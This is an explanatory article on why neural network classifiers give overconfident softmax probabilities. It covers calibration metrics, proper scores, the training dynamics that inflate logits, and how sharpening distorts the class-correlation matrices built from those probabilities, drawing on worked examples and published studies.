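# Overconfident neural network probabilities and what they do to the correlations between classes

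## What a classifier's probabilities are supposed to mean

A neural network classifier is a program that sorts inputs, such as photographs or sentences, into a fixed set of classes. It also returns a probability for each class. Engineers use these probabilities to decide when a person should check a prediction. Researchers also use them for something more demanding, as estimates of how uncertain the label itself is. They train smaller networks on the probabilities, use them to learn from unlabelled data, and try to predict from them how much human annotators will disagree. But many networks are overconfident, meaning that they give nearly all the probability to one class even when people would disagree about the input. Because the probabilities sum to one, this leaves little for the other classes.

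In an invented example, a photograph shows a vehicle at dusk, half hidden by a hedge. Out of a large pool of annotators, 70% would label it car, 25% truck and 5% dog. These shares, (0.70, 0.25, 0.05), are the photograph's label distribution, which gives the probability that each class would be the label for that input. The spread of this distribution is the photograph's label uncertainty. Given the same photograph, a network assigns probabilities of 0.956 to car, 0.0436 to truck and 0.0003 to dog.

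The network ranks the classes correctly but gets their proportions badly wrong. Its probabilities are the true ones cubed, then divided by the sum of the cubes. The true probabilities are in the ratio 14 : 5 : 1, so the network's are in the ratio 2,744 : 125 : 1. The probability of truck falls from one in four to one in 23, and that of dog from one in 20 to one in 2,870. Training on single labels tends to make outputs overconfident in this way, and over a whole dataset such outputs make cars and trucks seem much harder to confuse than they are.

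### From scores to probabilities

A classifier for K classes passes the input through its layers and ends with K raw scores, one per class. These are the logits. They can be negative, and they have no natural scale. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each and dividing by the sum:

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Here z_k is the logit of class k. Logits of 7.917, 4.828 and 0 have exponentials of about 2,744, 125 and 1, which softmax turns into the probabilities above. Adding the same constant to all three logits would leave the probabilities unchanged, because they depend only on the differences between logits. The difference between two logits determines the ratio of their classes' probabilities. Car's logit is 3.09 higher than truck's, which makes car 22 times as probable. Doubling that difference would square the ratio, to about 480.

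Most datasets attach a single label to each input and store it as a one-hot label, a vector with 1 for the labelled class and 0 everywhere else. Car is (1, 0, 0). Training adjusts the network's weights to lower the average cross-entropy between these labels and the outputs:

loss = −Σ_k y_k log p_k

All but one of the y_k are zero, so the sum reduces to minus the logarithm of the probability the network gave the labelled class.

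It is fair to wonder how a loss that reads only one of the K probabilities could get the others right. Silva Filho, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Classifier Calibration*, a survey of the field, take up this very worry. On an input of the first class, the predictions (0.8, 0.2, 0.0) and (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) earn the same loss. The difference appears only in the average over many inputs, some of which carry other labels. If labels occur with frequencies q, the expected loss of reporting p is

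−Σ_k q_k log p_k = H(q) + KL(q‖p)

The first term is the entropy of q, which no prediction can change. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is never negative and is zero only when p equals q. Expected cross-entropy is therefore lowest when the output is the label distribution itself. For the photograph, with natural logarithms, the sums come out like this:

| Label that turns up | How often | Loss if the output is (0.70, 0.25, 0.05) | Loss of the overconfident output |
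|---|---|---|---|
| car | 0.70 | 0.357 | 0.045 |
| truck | 0.25 | 1.386 | 3.134 |
| dog | 0.05 | 2.996 | 7.962 |
| average | | 0.746 | 1.213 |

The overconfident network saves a little on each car label and loses far more on the rest.

Richard and Lippmann (1991), in *Neural Network Classifiers Estimate Bayesian a posteriori Probabilities*, gave short proofs that networks trained with cross-entropy or squared error estimate the probability of each class given the input. The result requires plentiful training data, a complex enough network, and correct class frequencies in training. They also objected to a rule of thumb of the time, that outputs well away from zero and one are a sign of unfinished training, because such outputs may mean that the classes overlap.

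A network cannot represent every possible function, and the best member of a limited family may be miscalibrated. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) shows this with logistic regression. One class is spread evenly over the interval from −3 to 1 and the other from −1 to 3, so the true probability of the second class steps from 0 to one half to 1. Logistic regression can fit only a smooth S-curve or a flat line. The curve with the lowest cross-entropy is miscalibrated, although the flat line at one half would be perfectly calibrated. The paper adds that the guarantee of calibration concerns loss on the whole population, whereas training lowers loss on a finite sample, and the two can differ greatly when a large network is trained on a small dataset.

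The argument above also needs each label to be a random draw from the label distribution, so that photographs like this one are labelled truck a quarter of the time. Many datasets instead collect several annotations and keep only the majority choice, so the disagreement is lost before training starts. Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, call this choice the voted label. The voted label for this photograph is car practically every time. Expected cross-entropy is then lowest at (1, 0, 0), so a network that reports 0.956 is still underconfident. Tao and colleagues note that using the share of annotators who chose each class as the target restores the original guarantee. Whether a network counts as overconfident can therefore depend on which labels the comparison uses.

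### Two readings of a spread-out prediction

If a network reports roughly one third for each of three classes, the probabilities alone don't show why. The image may be ambiguous, or it may clearly show a dog of a breed missing from the training data, so that the network has not learned which label is right.

*Interpreting Predictive Probabilities* (Baan, Fernández and colleagues, 2024) finds that researchers on language systems interpret these probabilities in two ways, often without saying which they mean. Some take them to indicate how likely the model's answer is to be wrong, while others expect them to match the share of annotators who would choose each label. Even standard explanations of calibration mix the two interpretations. The statement that an event given a probability of 70% should happen 70% of the time doesn't specify whether the event is a class occurring or a prediction being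 right. The paper proposes using the output vector to represent human variation and a separate mechanism to estimate the chance of error. A strong argument for this separation is that ordinary training produces a single function from inputs to probabilities, and nothing in it tracks how far off that function might be.

The distinction hardly matters for a bet on one label, since the fair price would be the same either way. It matters when choosing a remedy, because more training data would help with the strange dog but not with the vehicle behind the hedge.

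Statisticians call the two sources aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating both together, describes aleatoric uncertainty as what would remain even if we knew the true probabilities, and epistemic uncertainty as lack of knowledge about those probabilities, which should shrink as data accumulate. Aleatoric uncertainty is usually called irreducible, which is true only for a fixed description of the input. A second photograph, taken from the other side of the hedge, might remove the uncertainty.

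The term "aleatoric" is used inconsistently. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) collects cases where it has meant the randomness of the training data, the randomness of the evaluation data, and an average computed from the model's own predictions. With finite data, that average may be a poor estimate of the uncertainty that would remain after unlimited data. These quantities can differ a great deal. Here it is enough to distinguish the label distribution, which depends on the photograph and the people who label it, from the softmax vector, which is the network's output. Asking another hundred annotators would reveal more about the label distribution, while running the same network on the same photograph another hundred times would not.

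### Overconfidence and two kinds of calibration

The confidence of a prediction is the probability that the network gives to the class it picks. A network is overconfident when its confidence is higher than the rate at which its predictions are correct. A single prediction is either right or wrong, so every test of overconfidence pools many inputs.

The most common standard is top-class calibration, which requires that a share p of the predictions made with confidence p be correct. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) used this standard and made overconfidence a standard concern in deep learning. It compared a five-layer network of an old design with a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. The old network's average confidence closely matched its accuracy. The deeper network was more accurate, but its average confidence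 was much higher than its accuracy.

The usual summary figure is the expected calibration error, or ECE. It sorts n predictions into M bins by confidence and averages the gaps:

ECE = Σ_m (|B_m| / n) · |acc(B_m) − conf(B_m)|

Here |B_m| is the number of predictions in bin m, acc(B_m) is the share of them that are correct, and conf(B_m) is their average confidence. If a classifier makes 100 predictions with confidence 0.95 and 80 are correct, the gap is 0.95 − 0.80 = 0.15. With no other predictions, the ECE is also 0.15. Adding 300 predictions with confidence 0.70, of which 210 are correct, lowers the ECE to 0.0375. The first 100 are as overconfident as before, but three quarters of the predictions are now in a bin with no gap.

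The formula also discards the sign of each gap, so a high ECE need not mean overconfidence. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, tested newer image models on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes. ConvNeXt, a newer design, was right 86.2% of the time and had an ECE of 0.094, while an older Vision Transformer was right 81.8% of the time and had an ECE of 0.038. ConvNeXt's ECE was higher because it was underconfident, meaning that it was right more often than its probabilities implied. The 2017 finding therefore describes certain networks and ways of training them, and does not necessarily hold for every later model.

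A more basic limit of ECE is that it uses only one number per prediction, the top class's probability. Full calibration requires that, among inputs given the same probability vector, the frequency of each class exactly equals its predicted probability. *Calibration tests in multi-class classification* (2019) illustrates the difference with the prediction (0.4, 0.3, 0.3). Top-class calibration requires only that predictions with a top value of 40% are correct 40% of the time, whereas full calibration requires that inputs with this prediction fall into the three classes in the proportions 40%, 30% and 30%.

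The weaker standard can miss things that matter. In *Evaluating model calibration in classification*, Vaicenavicius, Widmann and colleagues (2019) imagine two classifiers for a self-driving car that both give 0.9 to "no creature". One gives the remaining 0.1 to a person, the other to an animal. A check of the top class treats the two outputs as identical, though the car might well need to respond differently. They also construct a classifier that is calibrated for its top class, and for each class taken separately, but whose full probability vectors are wrong. Where it reports (0.1, 0.6, 0.3), the true frequencies are (0.0, 0.7, 0.3), and where it reports (0.3, 0.6, 0.1), they are (0.4, 0.5, 0.1). The errors at 0.6 cancel when averaged, so a check of the top class misses them. Anyone who wants to know how often truck is the alternative to car needs full calibration, and a low ECE is little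 evidence of it.

Even full calibration does not guarantee the right label distribution for each input. Suppose half the images in a collection are like the dusk photograph and half show unmistakable cars. A network that reports (0.85, 0.125, 0.025) for every image is fully calibrated, because those are the true label frequencies over the collection, but that distribution is wrong for each individual image.

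### Proper scores and what they add up

To catch that failure takes a measure that rewards telling inputs apart as well as getting frequencies right. Proper scores do both. A score is proper if a forecaster gets the best expected result by reporting the distribution that the outcome really follows, and strictly proper if no other report does as well; Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, give the standard statement. The two in common use are

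log loss = −log p_y

Brier score = Σ_k (p_k − y_k)²

where p_y is the probability that the forecaster gave to the label that occurred. Lower is better for both. Log loss is the cross-entropy with a one-hot label under another name, and it has no upper limit: a forecaster who gives zero to something that then happens pays an infinite penalty. The Brier score never exceeds 2.

The average of a strictly proper score is the sum of calibration error and refinement error. Let C be the actual label frequencies among inputs that receive the same output. Calibration error is the average divergence between the output and C (squared distance for the Brier score, Kullback–Leibler divergence for log loss). Refinement error is the loss that would remain if every output were replaced by its C, and it is high when inputs of different classes share the same output. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition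 of Proper Scores* (Bröcker, 2008) extended this kind of split from two outcomes to any finite number. *Rethinking Early Stopping* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) describes calibration error as the loss that the best possible transformation of the outputs would remove, and refinement error as the loss that would remain.

Silva Filho and colleagues give a small example of how a score divides into calibration error and refinement error. A model produces only two different outputs for ten inputs. Four inputs get (0.9, 0.1, 0.0), and three of them belong to the first class. The other six get (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), but one belongs to the first class, three to the second and two to the third. The average Brier score is 0.71, of which 0.19 is calibration error and 0.52 is refinement error. The average log loss is 1.12, of which 0.29 is calibration error and 0.83 is refinement error. Correcting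 the two output vectors would remove the 0.19 from the Brier score.

The remaining 0.52 has two parts. A model that output the true label distribution for every input would still score 0.45, which is the label uncertainty in the data. The other 0.07 arises because those six inputs are of two kinds, with different features and different label distributions, and the model gives them all the same output. A later correction can't separate the two kinds, because it uses only that output.

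Calibration alone is a poor goal. *CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of correction methods, points out that the easiest way to calibrate any classifier is to discard its outputs and always report the overall class frequencies. This reduces calibration error to about zero but raises refinement error to its maximum. The benchmark ranks methods by their improvement in Brier score and uses ECE as a diagnostic.

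The dusk photograph illustrates the opposite problem. Suppose that the network distorts every image's label distribution in the same way, by cubing the probabilities and renormalising them. Cubing is reversible, so two images with different label distributions still get different outputs, and all the avoidable loss is calibration error. On this photograph, that error adds 0.11 to the expected Brier score (0.556 against 0.445 for the true distribution) and 0.47 to the log loss. Taking cube roots and renormalising would recover the true probabilities of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05 exactly. If the network cubed the probabilities for only some images, there would be no such easy repair, because an output of 0.956 could come from either kind of image.

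## Why training drives one probability towards one

A network in training never receives the label distribution of the dusk photograph. It receives one label, most likely car, and it receives the same label again on every pass through the dataset. The derivative of the loss determines what this does to the logits. Substituting the softmax formula into the cross-entropy gives, for an input with label y,

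loss = −z_y + log Σ_j exp(z_j)

The derivative of the first term with respect to logit k is −1 if k is the labelled class and 0 otherwise. The derivative of the second is exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j), which is p_k. So

∂loss/∂z_k = p_k − y_k

where y_k is the one-hot label. Gradient descent, the standard training procedure, changes the weights in small steps that move each logit against its derivative. The labelled class's logit therefore goes up and all the others go down. At the network's output for the dusk photograph, with the label car, the derivatives are about −0.0439 for car, 0.0436 for truck and 0.0003 for dog. The network already gives car far too much probability, and the next step gives it more.

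These derivatives would all be zero only if the output were exactly (1, 0, 0). Softmax can't produce that vector from finite logits, because an exponential is always positive. Training therefore keeps pushing the output towards (1, 0, 0), however close it already is.

If the photograph instead appeared each time with a label newly drawn from a distribution q, the average derivative would be p_k − q_k. At the overconfident output, this is 0.256 for car, −0.206 for truck and −0.050 for dog, so training would lower car's logit and raise the other two until the output reached q = (0.70, 0.25, 0.05).

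### Larger logits always lower the training loss

The loss on one example can also be written in terms of the gaps between the labelled class's logit and the others:

loss = log(1 + Σ_{k≠y} exp(−(z_y − z_k)))

If the network classifies the example correctly, the correct class's logit z_y is larger than every other logit z_k. Multiplying all the logits by a constant above one widens every gap z_y − z_k, which shrinks every exponential in the loss and so lowers the loss. Once a network classifies its whole training set correctly, training can therefore always reduce the loss further by enlarging the last layer's weights, which scales up the logits without changing the predicted classes.

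Multiplying the logits by a constant c has the same effect as raising every probability to the power c and renormalising, which is called sharpening. For the dusk photograph, logits of 2.639, 1.609 and 0 would give the true probabilities, but the network's logits are 7.917, 4.828 and 0, which are three times as large (c = 3).

Suppose a two-class network classifies every training example correctly, with a logit gap of 1. On new examples it is right 90% of the time, and the gap is 1 whether it is right or wrong.

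| Logits multiplied by | Confidence | Average training loss | Average loss on new examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.313 | 0.413 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.127 | 0.327 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 0.507 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.00005 | 1.000 |

Accuracy on new examples is 90% in every row. The loss on new examples is lowest at a factor of about 2.2, where confidence is also 90%. Beyond that, the loss rises more on the 10% of examples the network gets wrong than it falls on the 90% it gets right. The training loss keeps falling as the factor grows, because the network classifies every training example correctly.

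Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, worked out how fast the growth goes. They studied linear classifiers on separable data, meaning data that some linear boundary divides without error. The loss then has no minimum at any finite weights. The proof is short. Take any weight vector that separates the data. Moving the current weights a little in its direction raises the margin of every training example, so the loss slopes downwards in that direction wherever the current weights are, and its gradient is never zero. But gradient descent with a suitable step size does drive the gradient towards zero, which is possible only if the weights grow without limit. After t steps they are

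w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t)

Here ŵ points in the direction of the maximum-margin boundary, which is as far as possible from the nearest training examples. The remainder ρ(t) stays bounded for almost every dataset, so the direction of the weights settles while their size keeps growing with the logarithm of training time.

The weights grow logarithmically because the loss contains exponentials, which make the gradient shrink exponentially as the weights grow. A quantity w that grows at the rate exp(−w) reaches about log t after time t. The training loss falls roughly as 1/t. The maximum-margin boundary will usually misclassify some new examples, and the loss on those grows with log t. Test loss can therefore rise without bound while test error is still falling.

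Soudry and colleagues prove a matching result for several classes with cross-entropy. For deep networks their theorem covers only special cases, such as training a single layer after the network's internal on-off switching has stopped. They did, however, train an ordinary convolutional network for 4,000 epochs (passes through the training data) on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, and it behaved much as the linear theory predicts:

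| Epoch | Size of last-layer weights | Training loss | Training error | Validation loss | Validation error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 13.6 | 0.1 | 4% | 0.52 | 12.4% |
| 400 | 20.3 | 0.002 | 0.07% | 0.77 | 9.1% |
| 4,000 | 27.5 | 0.00003 | 0% | 1.18 | 8.9% |

The weights grew by 6.7 while training time increased eightfold and by 7.2 while it increased tenfold, which is close to logarithmic growth. From this, Soudry and colleagues conclude that engineers should use validation error to decide when to stop training and ignore a rising validation loss, because the model is not really getting worse. This advice is sound when only the predicted class matters, but the model's probabilities did get worse, since its validation loss more than doubled.

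### One label per input hides ambiguity

To get every training example right, a network must fit labels on ambiguous images that could easily have been different. Suppose a training set contains 100 photographs much like the one at dusk, of which 70 are labelled car, 25 truck and 5 dog. A small network that can't tell them apart has to give them all the same output. The gradients from the three labels then cancel at (0.70, 0.25, 0.05), where the average loss is 0.746.

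A larger network may be able to tell the photographs apart by some irrelevant detail, such as a lamp post or a smudge on the lens. It can then give each one its own label with near certainty, and its average loss on them approaches zero. So the network with the lower training loss has lost the information about ambiguity. The loss formula does not prevent this, because an obvious truck and a doubtful shape that one annotator called a truck have the same one-hot label. The larger network is likely to be nearly certain about a new dusk photograph too, based on whichever training photographs the new one resembles.

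Cross-entropy's guarantee fails in practice because a large enough network can fit every label in a finite training set, even when similar inputs have conflicting labels, which no network can do over the whole population. If the dataset keeps only majority labels, all 100 photographs are labelled car, and even the small network assigns car a probability near one.

### Depth, width, batch normalisation and weight decay

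If spare capacity and unrestrained weights cause overconfidence, changing either should change it. Guo and colleagues ran such experiments, mostly with ResNets, which are image classifiers whose shortcut connections make very deep networks trainable. On CIFAR-100, they first varied the number of layers with the width fixed at 64 convolutional filters per layer, then varied the number of filters with the depth fixed at 14 layers. In both series, the ECE grew substantially with network size. Even the smallest networks had some calibration error, so size was not the only cause.

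They also compared a six-layer convolutional network with and without batch normalisation, a technique that keeps the values inside a network in a steady range during training. The version with batch normalisation was slightly more accurate but worse calibrated, whether the learning rate was high or low. In the last experiment, they trained a 110-layer ResNet with varying amounts of weight decay, which adds a penalty on the squared size of the weights to the loss. The only other regularisation came from data augmentation and batch normalisation. Calibration kept improving as weight decay increased well past the amount that gave the best accuracy.

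The argument about logit size most directly explains the weight decay result. With a penalty on large weights, scaling them up eventually adds more to the penalty than it takes off the rest of the loss, so the total loss has its minimum at a finite size. The argument also fits the effects of depth and width, because a larger network can more easily get the whole training set right. The effect of batch normalisation is harder to explain. It makes optimisation easier, so perhaps the same process just goes further in the same number of epochs, but Guo and colleagues found its effect on the final predictions hard to pinpoint.

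"On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks" reports that greater capacity and weaker regularisation go together with miscalibration, but says it "cannot claim causality". Its conclusion is bolder and speaks of "strong effects". The experiments changed one setting at a time, so they are decent evidence that these settings mattered for the networks tested. They are weaker evidence about other architectures, and they don't establish the mechanism.

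Guo and colleagues also trained a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100 with stochastic depth, a method that skips randomly chosen layers during training. When they cut the learning rate to a tenth at epoch 250, test error and test log loss both dropped immediately. The log loss then rose again while the error fell from 29% to 27%, the same pattern as in Soudry and colleagues' table. Guo and colleagues describe this as trading accurate probabilities for better classification. Log loss is the sum of calibration error and refinement error, so a natural explanation is that calibration error grew by more than refinement error shrank, although they did not measure the two separately.

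Larger models are not necessarily worse calibrated, even in theory. Clarté, Loureiro and colleagues (2022), in *On double-descent in uncertainty quantification in overparametrized models*, analysed a two-layer network in which only the last layer learns and the first keeps its random starting values. They used the best possible weight penalty and increased the number of parameters relative to the data. Calibration error followed a curve resembling double descent, in which error falls, rises and falls again as a model grows. They also found some tension between accuracy and calibration, because averaging over many plausible settings of the last layer gave well-calibrated probabilities but more classification errors.

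### Overconfidence with few parameters and plenty of data

Memorisation can't be the whole explanation, because models too small to memorise their training data can also be overconfident. Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) proved this for logistic regression in *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence*. In their setting, each input x has d independent, normally distributed features, and its label is 1 with probability σ(w*·x), where σ is the logistic function and w* is the true weight vector. The model therefore has exactly the right form, and the number of training examples n is much larger than d. Even so, for every predicted probability p between one half and one, the true frequency is lower than p. When n and d are both large, the gap is roughly a positive constant times d/n.

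The fitted weights equal the true weights w* plus an error. In many dimensions, a random error is nearly perpendicular to w*, so adding it makes the weight vector longer. The fitted scores therefore spread out more than the true scores, and an input with a high fitted score usually has a less extreme true score.

For example, suppose w* has length 1 and the error is perpendicular to it, with length 0.5. The fitted vector then has length 1.118. By Bai and colleagues' formula for the gap, an input's true score is on average 0.8 times its fitted score, with a standard deviation of 0.447 around that average. A prediction of 0.9 corresponds to a fitted score of 2.197. The true scores of such inputs average 1.758 and their true probabilities average 0.844, so predictions made with 90% confidence are right about 84% of the time. Most of the shortfall comes from the factor of 0.8. The rest arises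 because the logistic curve flattens at the top, so true scores below the average lower the probability by more than scores above it raise it.

In simulations by Bai and colleagues with 100 features and between 400 and 10,000 examples, logistic regression was overconfident at every sample size, and more so with fewer examples. It was also overconfident when trained on 25,000 real images from five CIFAR-10 classes, with 3,072 features per image. They then replaced the real labels with random draws from that fitted model, so that logistic regression was the correct model for the data. When they trained it again, it was even more overconfident.

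The theorem covers only linear models with two classes, normally distributed inputs and no penalty on the weights. Bai and colleagues note that a penalty will generally reduce the gap. The theorem also assumes that the number of features grows with the amount of data. In classical statistics, which holds the number of features fixed, overconfidence and underconfidence are about equally likely. The result does not extend to every model of this type. Bai and colleagues produced underconfidence by replacing the logistic function with a specially designed curve, though only for predictions between 0.50 and 0.51. The lesson for deep networks is that errors in the weights can inflate confidence even when the labels are drawn from the true probabilities and the network has not memorised them.

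### Far from the training data

For inputs that don't resemble the training data, overconfidence has a separate cause in the network's architecture. Many networks use the rectified linear unit (ReLU), a function that replaces negative values with zero and leaves positive ones alone. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that such networks assign one class a probability close to one if the input is scaled up far enough.

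A ReLU network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions with flat sides. Inside any one region, each logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. Now take an input x and multiply it by a growing number α. The path runs outwards in a straight line, and since the regions are finite in number and convex, it can't keep switching between them. From some point on it stays in a single region, where the logit of class k is

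z_k = α (v_k·x) + a_k

for some fixed v_k and a_k. The gap between the leading class and every other class then grows in proportion to α, and the leading class's probability tends to one. This holds for almost every direction, as long as no two classes have the same v in the final region. Dividing all logits by a fixed number, called a temperature, does not prevent it. The path just has to go further.

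Pixel values have a maximum, so the theorem doesn't apply directly to images. To test whether the effect still matters there, Hein and colleagues multiplied the pixel values of random noise images until the network gave one class a probability of 99.9%. The median factor was 8.1 for a CIFAR-10 network and only 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits. They then forced the pixels back into the permitted range. For all four datasets they tried, at least 98.7% of the images still got a confidence above 95%.

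Unscaled noise also got high confidence, though less extreme. The CIFAR-10 network gave blurred noise an average confidence of 0.825, compared with 0.949 for real test images. A uniform prediction over the ten classes would have a confidence of 0.1. Hein and colleagues reduced the confidence on noise to that level by adding noise images to the training set, with hardly any change in test error.

Unfamiliar photographs are a milder case than scaled-up noise. Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021), in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, start from the puzzle that confidence does fairly well at detecting images from outside the training data, although critics say it should be useless for this. If z now stands for the vector of features entering the last layer and w_k for the last-layer weights of class k, the logit of class k is

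‖w_k‖ ‖z‖ cos θ_k

where θ_k is the angle between the two vectors. The length of the feature vector multiplies every logit of that input, exactly as the constant c did earlier. Filters trained to detect wheels or fur respond weakly to images that contain neither, so unfamiliar images tend to produce short feature vectors, small logits and lower confidence.

In the benchmarks that Pearce and colleagues collected, networks were less confident about a random unfamiliar image than a random familiar one between 75% and 99% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Methods designed to detect unfamiliar images usually added only one to five percentage points. Hein and colleagues' theorem is therefore best taken as proof that a ReLU network has no built-in protection against false certainty, but it is a poor guide to how confident a network will be about an ordinary photograph of something new.

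### How large the gap is, and when it reverses

Guo and colleagues measured the ECE of many networks before any correction, with 15 bins of equal width. Some of their figures:

| Dataset | Network | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet, 110 layers | 16.53% |
| CIFAR-100 | Wide ResNet, 32 layers | 15.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | LeNet, 5 layers | 4.85% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet, 110 layers | 4.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | LeNet, 5 layers | 3.02% |
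| ImageNet | DenseNet, 161 layers | 6.28% |
| ImageNet | ResNet, 152 layers | 5.48% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | ResNet, 152 layers, stochastic depth | 0.44% |

The expected calibration error (ECE) doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence, but Bai and colleagues also report the Wide ResNet's average confidence, 87%, and its accuracy, 72%. The 15-point gap matches the network's ECE. This can happen only if nearly all the bins err in the same direction, so practically all of its calibration error was overconfidence.

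Calibration error depends on the dataset as well as the network. The 110-layer ResNet had an ECE of 16.53% on CIFAR-100 and 4.6% on CIFAR-10. Part of the reason is that an accurate classifier has little room to be overconfident. The network trained on the house numbers was wrong only 1.98% of the time, so its average confidence could exceed its accuracy by at most 1.98 percentage points. Guo and colleagues found that the ratio of its ECE to its error rate was similar to that of the other networks.

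Four years later the trend towards worse calibration had not continued. In *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) compared recent image classifiers on ImageNet. Several newer families were both more accurate and better calibrated than the networks of 2017. They included Vision Transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, and MLP-Mixer, which also does not use convolutions. Most models were still slightly overconfident on ordinary ImageNet images, and they became more overconfident as the images differed more from the training data, for example because they were blurred.

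Neither model size nor the amount of pretraining data fully explains the improvement. Within most families, the larger models had somewhat higher calibration error, as in 2017, but they were also more accurate. Minderer and colleagues pretrained one family of ResNets on 1.3 million, 12.8 million and 300 million images before fine-tuning on ImageNet, and the number of images had no consistent effect on calibration. Longer pretraining made the models more accurate but slightly worse calibrated. They speculate that architecture is important, since the best-calibrated families used no convolutions.

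Minderer and colleagues used 100 bins holding equal numbers of predictions, so their ECE figures are not directly comparable with those from 2017. With more bins, each bin has fewer predictions and its measured accuracy is noisier. The ECE adds up absolute gaps, so this noise inflates the total instead of cancelling out, and the effect is smaller for more accurate models. In one set of ResNets corrected for general overconfidence, the number of bins therefore determined whether more accurate models had higher or lower ECE. The comparison between model families is more reliable, because Minderer and colleagues found largely the same relationships with the Brier score and log loss, which need no bins.

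One model family in their study, EfficientNet-NoisyStudent, was clearly underconfident. It was also the only family trained with label smoothing, which moves a little of each label's probability to the other classes. The derivative p_k − y_k can then reach zero at finite logits, so training no longer keeps pushing one probability towards one. ConvNeXt, the newer design that Hekler and colleagues tested in 2025, was also underconfident on ImageNet.

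In *LiNiO2/NiO Phase Prediction Using Artificial Neural Networks*, Scheunert, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) trained two convolutional networks to recognise a crystal's orientation from its electron diffraction pattern. One network handled lithium nickel oxide, a battery material, and the other handled nickel oxide, which forms as the battery degrades. Each orientation in the training data was a separate class, so both networks had many thousands of classes. Both were "very underconfident". To match confidence to accuracy, Scheunert and colleagues divided the logits by temperatures of 0.41 and 0.35 (multiplying them by about 2.4 and 2.9), whereas an overconfident network needs a temperature above one.

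They chose these temperatures to close the gap between confidence and accuracy. Fitting by log loss is more usual and might give somewhat different values. They don't explain the underconfidence, but several features of the training would have held the logits down. The simulated patterns contained random noise, and neighbouring classes were orientations only a degree or two apart, which makes it hard to classify every training example correctly. Training also ended once the validation loss stopped improving, before the long phase in which logits keep growing and test loss gets worse.

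Stopping at that point should leave confidence about right, but these networks were much less confident than that. Dropout, which Scheunert and colleagues applied between the last layers, is a more likely cause. Dropout switches off random units during training and leaves them all on afterwards. The training loss therefore reflects the mistakes of weakened versions of the network, and the logits that suit those versions may be too small for the complete one.

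## How overconfidence changes the correlations between classes

Overconfidence also changes the small probabilities, which many researchers use to learn which classes are easy to confuse. If a network often gives truck a fair share of the probability on photographs of cars, and hardly ever gives dog any, it probably has trouble telling cars from trucks. The class-correlation matrix summarises such patterns over a whole dataset. Its entry for classes a and b is the average, over n inputs, of the product of their probabilities:

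M_ab = (1/n) Σ_i p_a(x_i) p_b(x_i)

If we draw two labels independently from the network's output for the same input, the product p_a p_b is the probability that the first is a and the second is b. All the entries therefore sum to one, and the off-diagonal mass, which is the sum of the entries for pairs of different classes, is the probability that the two labels differ. The word "correlation" is loose here, because the formula does not subtract the average probabilities as a statistical correlation would.

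For a single input, the probabilities sum to one, so

Σ_{a≠b} p_a p_b = (Σ_k p_k)² − Σ_k p_k² = 1 − Σ_k p_k²

The off-diagonal mass of M is one minus the sum of squared probabilities, averaged over inputs. It reaches its maximum of 1 − 1/K when every output is uniform over the K classes, and it falls to zero as the outputs approach one-hot vectors. Jiang, Liu and Shen (2026), in *Discovering and Preserving Category Correlation Knowledge via Adaptive Reciprocal Knowledge Distillation*, give the same proof for one input and conclude that a very confident network's matrix is nearly diagonal. If the top class gets probability 1 − ε and ε is small, the off-diagonal mass is close to 2ε, so a network with 99% confidence on every input has a mass of about 0.02 regardless of the images.

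The dusk photograph, with true probabilities of 0.70 for car, 0.25 for truck and 0.05 for dog, gives these entries:

| Pair | From the true distribution | From the overconfident output | Shrinks by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| car–truck | 0.175 | 0.0416 | 4.2 |
| car–dog | 0.035 | 0.00033 | 105 |
| truck–dog | 0.0125 | 0.000015 | 824 |
| off-diagonal mass | 0.445 | 0.084 | 5.3 |

The mass, which counts each pair twice (once in each order), falls by a factor of about five, but the three pairs shrink by very different factors. The car–truck entry is 5 times the car–dog entry under the true distribution and 125 times under the network's.

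Sharpening with power c turns each entry p_a p_b into (p_a p_b)^c / S², where S is the sum of the probabilities after each is raised to the power c. All pairs share the same S, so their order on one input stays the same, but the ratio between two entries is raised to the power c. With c = 3, a ratio of 5 becomes 5³ = 125. If overconfidence is pure sharpening, the most likely confusion on one photograph can still be read from the network's output, but finding how much more likely it is than the next requires undoing the sharpening.

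### Averaging can reverse the order

Overconfidence is guaranteed to preserve the order of class pairs only within a single input. Suppose a collection contains 90 images with true probabilities of 0.9 for car and 0.1 for truck, and ten images with 0.5 for cat and 0.5 for dog. Over all the images, the products of the two probabilities sum to 90 × 0.09 = 8.1 for car–truck and 10 × 0.25 = 2.5 for cat–dog. Two independent annotators of the same image would therefore split between car and truck more than three times as often as between cat and dog.

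Cubing and renormalising every output changes the car images' probabilities to 0.9986 and 0.0014 and reduces their total to 0.12. The cat–dog images do not change, because the cubes of two equal numbers are equal, so their total stays at 2.5. Cat–dog now looks like the main confusion in the collection, with a total about 20 times that of the car images.

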